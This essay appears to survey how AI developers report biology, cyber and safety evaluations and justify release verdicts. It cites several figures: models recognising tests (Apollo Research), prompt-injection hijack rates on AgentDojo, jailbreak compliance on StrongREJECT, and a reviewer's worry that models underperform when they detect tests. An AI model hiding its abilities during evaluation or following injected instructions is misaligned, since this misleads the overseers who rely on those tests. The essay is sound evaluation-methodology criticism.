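Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared release documents from four developers and found this structure unusually valuable because it separates what a model can do from the risk of the product built on it. Samadi also warned that the structure raises the standard of evidence for the safeguards, since the final verdict now rests on them. Meta's results on its safeguards are mixed. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns got Muse Spark to break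 Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. That test covered prohibited content in general, and Meta ran it on the model without the finished product's extra protections, so it does not directly contradict the 98% refusal rate on biology. The result does suggest that refusal of straightforward requests is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could get.

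The outside evaluator Apollo Research also found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta investigated and found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the release decision.

Meta's verdict still depends on a judgement that outsiders cannot reproduce. In its summary of the risk assessment, Meta wrote that Muse Spark had shown "sufficient performance" to earn the high rating, but did not say what score would have been insufficient. The weapons thresholds in its current *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are based on the amount of uplift a model provides, which no benchmark measures directly. In version 1.1 of the old framework, Meta based the thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, but it now bases them on how far a model would "substantially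 contribute" to one. The new test is easier to meet, since a model can contribute substantially to an attack that was already possible by other means. Even if Meta published its Llama 4 verdict now, readers could not compare it directly with the one for Muse Spark.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed a version that coordinates several copies of the model and concluded that its risk levels were unchanged. Muse Spark 1.1 came out in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* has an appendix of sample sizes and confidence intervals. Meta has therefore corrected the omission in its newer reports, but not for Llama 4. The Future of Life Institute's later 2025 comparison still found no risk classification, methods or scope for that model's chemical and biological tests. The Muse Spark verdict also applies only to a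 product whose safeguards Meta controls, so a model with downloadable weights would need a different argument.

### xAI's thresholds after Grok 4

xAI kept publishing scores, while the few limits it had set disappeared.

| xAI framework | Numerical limits |
|---|---|
| Drafts, February 2025 | Placeholder limits on test scores |
| August 2025 | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; dishonesty below 1 in 2 on MASK |
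| December 2025 | The same two limits |
| June 2026 | None |

xAI (2025) revised its framework that December and repeated its plan to add thresholds for other tests. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but does not define them. It also drops the list of named tests.

The Grok 4.20 card, published in April 2026 under the December framework, improved on its predecessor by giving human baselines for all the biology and chemistry tests. xAI wrote in the text that Grok 4.20 did worse than people on CloningScenarios, a test of planning genetic experiments, but in the table the model scored 67% and people 60%. The card also lists the older Grok 4 at 55% on VCT, although xAI had originally reported 60% and 71%. A switch from text-only questions to the full test might account for this, but xAI did not explain the change.

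Two results also worsened between the Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 cards, which xAI did not mention. In AgentDojo, a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model that is using tools, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. The share of malicious tasks that the model carried out in AgentHarm rose from 14% to 30%. The test conditions may have differed, but xAI wrote in the Grok 4.20 card that its training had greatly improved the system's resistance to attack. It also wrote that it was releasing the model with safeguards "appropriate for its capability threshold", without saying what that threshold was.

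xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, published xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) in August 2026, about six weeks before the launch of Grok 4.7 that Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. The Grok 4.6 card fills one of the holes in the original Grok 4 card by reporting refusals of dangerous biology and chemistry requests separately. The model refused all of them in xAI's internal tests. In a separate set of general jailbreaks called StrongREJECT, it complied with 3.9% of the requests, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5.

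xAI previously published scores with no verdict on capability. For Grok 4.6, it also compared the model's knowledge with a threshold, for the first time in these cards. It wrote that the model "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge" (FAIF is its name for the framework) and concluded that the model would give limited practical help to "an already-trained actor". That conclusion does not cover people without training, whom a knowledgeable model might help more. The framework in force contains no thresholds for dual-use knowledge, so nobody outside the company can check the verdict against the published scores.

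The biology section of the Grok 4.6 card no longer has human baselines either. The model scored 67.4% on VCT without safeguards, compared with the expert average of 22.1% that xAI cited for Grok 4. If xAI has a separate threshold for that test, it must be more than three times the expert average, though different question formats may account for part of the gap between the model's score and the experts'. A year earlier, xAI called Grok 4's biology its area of highest concern when the API version scored 60%.

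## OpenAI's o3: published scores that did not explain the verdict

xAI published Grok 4's scores without a capability threshold to compare them with. OpenAI already had a written threshold when it released o3, a reasoning model, in April 2025. In the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) also reported four biology tests, three of them with human baselines. It concluded that neither model reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks or AI self-improvement, but it did not explain how the biology scores supported that conclusion.

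OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety framework the company had revised a day earlier, sets the threshold. A model reaches High in biology if it gives "novices" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Novices are people with a basic technical background in a relevant field. OpenAI may release a High model only if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A higher level, Critical, covers models that could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

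The revision also dropped the levels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. "Below High" therefore covers everything from a model with little knowledge of biology to one that almost reaches High. In the o3 card, OpenAI warned that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices", and said it expected them to cross the threshold in the near future. Readers could tell that the decision was close, but not why OpenAI had placed o3 below High.

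### Four biology tests

OpenAI tested the launch version of o3 and a "helpful-only" version, which it had trained to answer even unsafe requests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human baseline | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write accurate answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Helpful-only version above 20% at every stage; launch version refused all operational planning |
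| Virology troubleshooting | Choose the right answer to a problem in a virology experiment | 40% (average) | 59% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Explain how to fix an error in a laboratory protocol | 54% (expert consensus), 42% (median expert) | Below 54%; only the helpful-only version with web browsing beat 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people usually pick up in the field | 80% (expert consensus), 63% (expert at the 80th percentile) | Between 63% and 80% |

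The long-form results are not very reassuring. OpenAI noted that the test was reaching saturation, meaning that better models no longer score noticeably higher, and that the helpful-only models seemed able to put together information from all five stages. On virology, both o3 and GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the average human score, so beating that baseline cannot have been enough for a High verdict.

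ProtocolQA best supports the verdict, because most versions of o3 scored below the median expert. On tacit knowledge, o3 outscored roughly four in five individual experts but scored below their consensus.

OpenAI summarised these results as showing that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. The verdict therefore depends on the difference between helping experts and helping novices, yet none of the four tests involved novices. A trial with novices, like the one by Panoplia Laboratories, would test this directly. Comparing a model's scores with those of experts is an uncertain substitute, because a model that falls short of an expert consensus could still give a novice substantial help, and one that outscores experts on written tests might be of little use to someone who cannot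 do the laboratory work. The second possibility is probably the best defence of OpenAI's verdict, but OpenAI did not make that argument in the card.

### The unpublished cut-offs

OpenAI had cut-off scores but published none of those for o3's biology tests. According to its framework, each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is below High. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The group bases its decision on "holistic judgment" as well as the scores.

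The card is consistent with at least two accounts of the decision. In one, o3 stayed below every indicative threshold and the group applied a rule it had set beforehand. In another, o3 crossed one or more thresholds and the group decided from other evidence that the model was still below High. The second decision could have been sound, but it would have needed a separate explanation.

The only human baselines that no tested version of o3 beat were the two expert consensus scores, 54% on ProtocolQA and 80% on tacit knowledge. If OpenAI based its cut-offs on human performance, these are the most likely candidates. This is a guess, and it doesn't settle whether o3 would have had to pass one or both.

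The published scores explain the cyber verdict well for one test but not for the other. OpenAI wrote that o3 did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, of which it solved 59% when allowed 12 attempts at each. The card says OpenAI compares this result with thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, but the framework describes those thresholds only in words. The other test is easier to interpret because o3 could not complete an attack on either of the two simulated networks OpenAI built, even with hints. It succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the solution code.

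Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, also based its conclusion on its results. It reported in the same card that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. From these scores and the weaknesses it saw in how the model worked, it concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

OpenAI promised in its framework to publish its reasoning for deployment decisions, with redactions where necessary to protect safety or intellectual property. Neither exception seems a strong reason to withhold a cut-off. Knowing the percentage that would have worried OpenAI could hardly help an attacker, though a detailed question about a pathogen might. OpenAI more plausibly feared that a single number would mislead, since each test is only a proxy for the danger and a model might pass a saturated test without being much more dangerous than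 its predecessor. But OpenAI could have published the number and explained why it gave the result little weight.

When it released Claude Opus 4 a month later, Anthropic published cut-offs for several tests. But when Reed and colleagues examined three reports, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, they found that none gave concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions about the model's capabilities.

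OpenAI's forecast that a model would soon cross the threshold held up well. In June 2025, its executives said they expected upcoming models to trigger the High classification (Fortune, 2025). On July 17, three months after the o3 verdict, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family that could also operate a web browser and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that OpenAI had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry and had activated the matching safeguards. The April card gave no cut-offs, so readers could not tell how close o3 had come to the same treatment.

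### One virology test, two formats

The virology questions OpenAI used to test o3 came from an early variant of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used the easier, single-answer format, in which o3 got the same score as the older o1. Even a reader who knew the test's cut-off could easily have concluded, wrongly, that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in virology experiments.

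SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, which it recommends, and the tie disappeared.

| Format | o1 | o3 | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% | 40% |
| Identify every correct answer | 35% | 44% | 22.1% |

A model can answer a question with one correct option by recognising that option or eliminating the others, without understanding all of them. To identify a full set of correct options, it has to judge every option correctly, so a small gain in accuracy on each option can produce a larger gain in its score. For example, if a question has five options and the model's judgements of them are independent, raising its accuracy on each option from 81% to 85% raises its chance of getting the whole question right from about 35% (0.81⁵) to about 44% (0.85⁵). Real questions won't follow this arithmetic exactly.

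Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have saturated. A test could saturate at a score as low as 59% if many of the remaining questions were ambiguous or required knowledge that neither model had.

Chance may also have played a part. With 350 questions, a score of 59% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, enough to hide a modest improvement. OpenAI's confidence intervals would not fully capture this, because they measure how much the model's results vary when it repeats the same questions, not how much they depend on which questions are in the test. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its intervals could be too narrow for small tests. SecureBio's final version of the test also had slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole change.

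The format also affects the comparison with people. In the easier version, o3 scored about one and a half times the human average, compared with twice the average in the harder version. This comparison is rough because OpenAI did not describe the people behind its 40% baseline, but it suggests that the easier format understated o3's lead over people as well as its progress since o1.

OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, because it came out after the card. OpenAI also named the format it used, which made the later comparison possible. But it did not warn in the card that the choice of format could affect the result.

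OpenAI handled ProtocolQA much better. It took 108 multiple-choice questions from a FutureHouse dataset and removed the options, so that the model had to explain in its own words how to fix a failed experiment. It wrote that this made the test harder and more realistic. For a suitable baseline, it gave the new version to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. It also warned that models might have seen online discussions of the original questions. Reed and colleagues single out this explanation as very clear. ProtocolQA met 11 of 20 criteria on the STREAM checklist, compared with 8 of 22 for OpenAI's long-form questions.

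OpenAI has since adopted a harder virology format in at least one card. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model that OpenAI tested on medicinal chemistry and genomics, lists "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" among its biology tests.

### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, argued in June 2025 that these gaps were common across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results as evidence that their models were not too dangerous, but many of the results looked strong, and the companies mostly did not explain why such results indicated safety. He wrote that OpenAI had not explained how it translated o3's scores into uplift or what results would have changed its mind.

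His summary of the biology scores was a little harsh. He wrote that the model matched or substantially outperformed experts on three of the four tests, which glosses over ProtocolQA, where o3 mostly did worse than the median expert. But his central point doesn't depend on that test, because even if the four results are reassuring on balance, OpenAI did not explain why.

He also argued that companies underestimate their models through poor elicitation and disclose too little for outsiders to tell by how much. A tester might withhold a useful tool, or a model might give up early or put its answer in the wrong format. Real users can often fix such problems. In his most striking example, Anthropic reported scores on part of RE-Bench of 0.21 for one version of its Claude Sonnet model and 0.24 for the next, but the evaluator METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older version. The gap between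 METR's and Anthropic's scores for the older version was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two versions. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of infrastructure differences, so the figures do not isolate the effect of elicitation. Still, a reader who saw only Anthropic's scores would have had no sign of the problem.

The number of attempts also affects scores. Stein-Perlman noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro's RE-Bench score had been only about 0.15 before Google DeepMind recalculated it to allow for several attempts. OpenAI gave o3 twelve attempts at each hacking challenge, but Stein-Perlman criticised the company for giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks.

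OpenAI acknowledged the elicitation problem in general terms. It wrote that it had tried custom training, scaffolding and different prompts "where relevant", and that its results were a lower bound on what the models could do. It did not say which methods it used on which test or how much each one helped, so readers cannot judge how far above the lower bound o3's true ability might be.

Replies to Stein-Perlman were mixed. One reader defended high cut-offs, arguing that tests exaggerate practical ability because they don't require a model to remember and learn over a long project. Since this already makes the tests too easy, the reader thought poor elicitation mattered less, but agreed that Anthropic should be more open about its reasoning. Another supported the complaint about elicitation, reporting that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software flaws and arguing that testers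 who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill. A third asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation.

Even if the first reply is right about the tests, it doesn't answer the criticism of the reporting. If OpenAI thinks a model can outscore experts without being much help to a novice, it can say so and give its reasons. Stein-Perlman asked for little more than this, which he thought should be easy. He recognised that better elicitation and outside accountability would take more resources.

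He did not expect test results to change companies' safeguards or release decisions much, and he was not convinced that the results helped governments either. OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT agent a few weeks later gives some reason to be less pessimistic, since its High classification brought extra safeguards. Published cut-offs would help to show whether test scores drove that classification.

### GPT-6.2: tests sorted by threshold

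OpenAI now shows more of the connection between its tests and its verdicts. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It has separate headings for the tests of High biological capability, the tests of Critical capability, and "additional informational assessments". The o3 card had a single list of biology tests for the whole category.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) points out that OpenAI describes some of the card's newer biology tests as exploratory, which helps readers work out which results matter. Bio-Probe, one of these tests, uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asks the model to estimate how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis. EUREKA-Bench measures whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. Both could reveal something important about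 a model's usefulness to scientists, but by calling them exploratory, OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as established measures of danger.

Even after sorting the tests by verdict, readers need to know what score on a Critical test would count as reaching Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed review of the card, found that results had fallen slightly on the High-level biology tests and improved slightly on the Critical-level ones. He doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident that they don't", so the scores evidently did not settle the question even for a close reader of these cards. He also worried that the models might be recognising tests and underperforming, a problem that no cut-off would solve.

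SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the organisation's own biology tests, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

The verdicts have also changed since o3. OpenAI judged that both GPT-6.2 models reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and that Astra, but not Sol, reached High in AI self-improvement. The written conditions for these levels still leave room for judgement. When OpenAI explained its cyber assessment of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, it set out two ways to reach Critical, neither of which includes a number. A model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many" well-defended critical systems without human help, or it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

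A missing cut-off matters more when a developer clears its own model than when it decides the model is dangerous, because a verdict of danger calls for stronger safeguards. For GPT-6.2, readers therefore most need the cut-offs that kept Sol below High in AI self-improvement and both models below Critical in biology. The biology decision has the larger consequences, because under the 2025 framework OpenAI would have to halt further development of a model that reached Critical in that category until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level.

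## Claude Opus 4: published cut-offs and a verdict of "cannot rule out"

Anthropic published cut-off scores for most of its biology tests when it released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, whereas OpenAI kept its cut-offs for o3's biology tests private. Readers of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) can compare many of the scores with the levels that would have worried the company and see where its verdict departs from those levels.

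Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards against the theft of a model's weights and its misuse to build weapons. Its safety framework calls for ASL-3 once a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured that help against what people could do with the tools of 2023. It did not find that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule this out, as it had for Sonnet 4.

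Most of the tests were what Anthropic calls "rule-out" evaluations. A low score is evidence that the model lacks something it would need to be dangerous, while a high score only removes a reason for thinking it safe. "Rule-in" evaluations have a higher bar, and clearing it is evidence that the model is dangerous. They are harder to run because they usually involve trials with people.

### The uplift trial

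Anthropic ran a human uplift trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers with such a trial.

Anthropic recruited the participants, whom it describes as novices, through two contractors. Groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days to draft a detailed plan. The control group could use only basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the main steps of acquiring a weapon.

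| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if uplift was 2.8 times or less, and significant if it was 5 times or more. It also reported that every participant made critical errors, so nobody produced a plan that would have worked as written.

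Dividing 63 by 25 gives 2.52, and the small difference from the reported 2.53 presumably comes from rounding. The ratio is below 2.8, so the risk was acceptable by Anthropic's own cut-off. But the company judged the ratio too close to the cut-off to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Because Anthropic published both the ratio and the cut-off, readers can see that it was more cautious than its own rule required.

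The "cannot rule out" verdict was reasonable because a small change in the control group's scores would have raised the ratio to 2.8. With the Opus 4 group at 63%, the control average would have had to be 22.5%. In a group of 8 to 10 people, one person scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have made that difference.

The margins of error matter even more, but Anthropic does not define the "±" in this trial. It could describe how widely individual participants' scores varied, or how uncertain each group's average was. Suppose it is a standard deviation, a measure of the spread among participants, and each group had nine members. The standard error of each average is then 13/√9, or about 4.3 points. For a ratio of two averages, the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale is roughly

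√((4.3/25)² + (4.3/63)²) ≈ 0.19

An approximate 95% range comes from dividing and multiplying 2.52 by e^(1.96 × 0.19), or about 1.4. Other meanings of "±" give wider ranges.

| If "±" means | Approximate 95% range for Opus 4's uplift |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation among nine participants | 1.7 to 3.6 times |
| 95% confidence interval for each average | 1.4 to 4.4 times |
| Standard error of each average | 0.8 to 7.5 times |

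These figures are rough, and correcting properly for such small groups would widen the range in the top row somewhat. All three ranges include 2.8, so the trial could not establish whether the true uplift was above or below the cut-off. Under either of the narrower readings, the trial is still good evidence that Opus 4 helped. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because the uplift is calculated by dividing by that group's small average. Recruiting more people without access to Claude would therefore have improved the estimate more than recruiting more people with access.

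The result that would have convinced Anthropic of a significant risk is less clear than the one that would have reassured it. The trial could not have reached the upper cut-off of 5 times, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans from everyone in the Opus 4 group would have produced an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic gives an alternative condition, "raw uplift ≥ 0.8", but does not explain it. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, that was also impossible, since the largest possible gain was 75. If it means an average score of 80% with Claude's help, it was possible and would have equalled an uplift of 3.2 times.

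Readers can compare the reported result with the published cut-offs of 2.8 and 5, but they cannot check how Anthropic chose those numbers. Anthropic attributes them to a threat analysis that the card does not include, and says that it uses a probabilistic model to estimate how uplift in a test translates into the real world. It acknowledges that written plans are a much weaker proxy for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and hands-on skill.

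### How mixed results became one verdict

Results from the other biology tests conflicted. In the long-form virology tasks, the model used software tools to work through a multi-step process for obtaining a pathogen, including the laboratory protocols. Anthropic ran the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with pictures and in its harder format.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
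| Long-form virology, task 1 | Below 50% rules out the threshold; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| VCT | 22.1%, the average for human experts | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four LAB-Bench tests of laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Approaching on three |

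Opus 4 passed the cut-off for concern on VCT, but so had the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic considered the test saturated. Opus 4's score of 83% on the first virology task is more striking, because it was above the mark that was supposed to rule the threshold in. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4's performance on the two tasks increased its concern, but did not explain why a rule-in result had led only to a verdict of "cannot rule out".

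There are plausible reasons. The 83% is the best of five attempts, and the card does not specify whether Anthropic set the 80% mark with five attempts in mind. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models over three days, found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process but made critical errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers. A model can complete one task well and still fail at others an attacker would need. Anthropic did not make this argument in the card, though it would have taken only a sentence or two.

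Ruling out a threshold requires stronger evidence than failing to rule it out, so the verdict on Sonnet 4 deserves closer scrutiny. Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on both virology tasks, a range where Anthropic says more evaluation is needed. It beat the experts on VCT and tied with Opus 4 on the knowledge questions. The evidence for treating the two models differently came mostly from the uplift trial, the virology tasks and Deloitte's staff, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7. But the uplift trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further testing and did not expect it to change the outcome.

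These sources of evidence are also not fully independent. Deloitte graded the uplift trial, questioned the models, wrote the knowledge questions and helped develop the virology tasks. If its specialists misunderstood what makes a weapon hard to acquire, the same mistake could affect several results.

Anthropic combined the results by judgement. Its Frontier Red Team wrote a report covering the scores of every model version it had tested, not just the released one, which is a cautious way to handle scores that vary during training. A separate internal team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety framework, made the decision. Each cut-off applied to a single test, and Anthropic published no rule for combining them, which explains why Reed and colleagues found nothing in the card that would have falsified its conclusions.

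In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 because Opus 4 performed clearly better on key tests than the previous model, Sonnet 3.7. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy allows it to apply a higher standard even when it is not sure a model needs it, and that acting early gave it time to develop and refine the protections.

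This is sensible if releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do far more harm than adding safeguards to a model that doesn't need them. But it leaves open whether the model needed the safeguards, and a company that has already applied them has less reason to find out.

The published evidence also covers only part of the threshold. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested the models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish the results. Anthropic withheld some biology cut-offs and scores that it considered sensitive, but shared its complete assessment with outside testing partners.

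### What 17 out of 33 means

Readers cannot interpret some scores even with a published cut-off, and the bioweapons knowledge test is one example. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and outside experts graded the answers by hand. They compared the model with people who had answered the same questions in 2024, including novices with science degrees and experts with doctorates in relevant fields. Anthropic would have been concerned if a model had matched or beaten the experts on more than 80% of the questions (at least 27). Opus 4 beat them on 17, which Anthropic described as "well below the threshold of concern".

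A result of 17 out of 33 is slightly more than half, which is about what one would expect from a model exactly as knowledgeable as the experts if ties are rare. The same result could therefore be presented as reassuring, because it is far from the cut-off, or as alarming, because the model rivals specialists with doctorates.

Choosing between them requires knowing what the questions cover. Matching an expert on textbook material would be unremarkable, but matching one on the steps at which real weapons programmes have failed would be a serious finding. Anthropic published no sample question, which is common across the industry. It also did not give the number of experts or say whether the model had to beat their average answer or their best one. The cut-off counts ties in the model's favour, but the reported score of 17 counts only the questions on which the model did better, so its score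 under the cut-off's rule may have been higher.

Anthropic has a strong case for keeping the real questions secret. They might help an attacker, and a model trained on them could score well without understanding the subject. Publishing a harmless question of similar difficulty would avoid most of the danger, and readers would still learn a lot from it.

Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each scored 18 on this test. A difference of one question out of 33 is too small to be meaningful, and Anthropic warned that hand grading made the scores unreliable. But Opus 4 helped participants in the uplift trial much more than Sonnet 3.7 did, by 2.53 times compared with 1.53 times. Either the knowledge test was too noisy to detect the improvement, or it did not measure what made Opus 4 more useful. In both cases, a score far below the cut-off was weak evidence of safety.

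### Saturated tests and the higher threshold

When Anthropic called VCT saturated, it meant that even an older model had passed the human baseline. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of* uses the word differently and treats VCT as an exception among public biology tests, since models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the others. Both uses are reasonable, because a test that can no longer show that either of two models is safe can still show which one knows more.

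By 2026 this had happened to the long-form virology tasks as well. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the models that Anthropic compared scored between 79% and 100% on these tasks. Almost any score in that range would have exceeded the Opus 4 card's 80% mark. On VCT the models scored between 40% and 57%, at least 1.8 times the experts' average.

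Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which is close to the old ASL-3 threshold. A CB-2 model could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats its most capable models as having reached CB-1, so results on the saturated tests no longer determine a verdict, and the difficult question is whether a model has reached CB-2.

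Automated tests contribute much less to that verdict. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic lists several automated evaluations relevant to CB-1 and only one relevant to CB-2, alongside questioning by experts and trials with participants. This is partly unavoidable, because an automated test needs a criterion for a correct answer, which is hard to specify for an invention that does not exist yet and that nobody should build just to check the answer. Even in 2025, Anthropic had no fixed cut-off for two of its three biology evaluations at the level above ASL-3.

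Anthropic has become less sure of its verdicts as its models have improved. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the Opus 4 card, the level above ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, so Mythos 5 might have come close to crossing that older threshold. The newer threshold, for novel biological and chemical weapons, has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the update among recent policy changes. Verdicts from before and after it may not be directly comparable.

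For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged that the model was below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the verdict but criticised the decision for depending too heavily on subjective evaluations by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers were also concerned that no third party had checked the conclusion before release.

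The reviewers suspected poor elicitation in one automated test, a task on designing RNA sequences. The human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens, the units used to measure a model's output. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The prices they cite suggest a larger gap, with $50 for the tokens and $300 to $750 for a specialist's time, but leave out the cost of the processor. They asked Anthropic to show how the score changed with more computing effort, so that readers could judge how far the score was from the model's limit.

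Anthropic based its next verdict partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes the model as only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 in this area. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, so it too fell short of CB-2. This method is efficient, but any mistake in the earlier verdict carries over to the later one.

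### Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it also to be below CB-2. The verdict covers Claude Fable 5.2 too, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable.

The evidence for this verdict includes plenty of numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes several from an exercise in which people used the model to work on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or on a scenario involving rare earths:

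- No report that participants had produced to date scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 said so.

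The Mythos 5.2 figures mainly record people's opinions. Graders estimated how long it would have taken to do work that nobody did, and participants guessed how well they would have done without help. Grading plans in the Opus 4 trial also took judgement, but that trial compared people who used Claude with a control group who did not, and Anthropic had a published ratio with which to compare the result.

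The numbers are also mixed. Assuming an eight-hour working day, doing 15 days of work in 16 hours is a speed-up of about 7.5 times, and the estimate nearly doubled in the seven weeks after Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card. But even the best reports scored poorly on feasibility, and Anthropic gave more weight to this kind of evidence. It found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses but often overestimated how new an idea was, or cited research that was only loosely relevant. A team that needs a rare expert probably needs that expert's judgement most, so these weaknesses are a fair reason to conclude that the model cannot replace one.

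Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had pushed the model past the threshold. But he asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it, and said such decisions were ultimately "a function of vibes", though usually good ones. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, leading to a sudden, large improvement in what they can do, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

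His doubt seems justified, because the verdict depends on a few specific weaknesses. A user with good scientific judgement could supply what the model lacks. Better software for checking its ideas might do the same, as better scaffolding greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on memory flaws. Neither change would require a new model, so neither would lead to a new model card. Feasibility scores could also stay low through several releases and then rise quickly once a model could identify its bad ideas.

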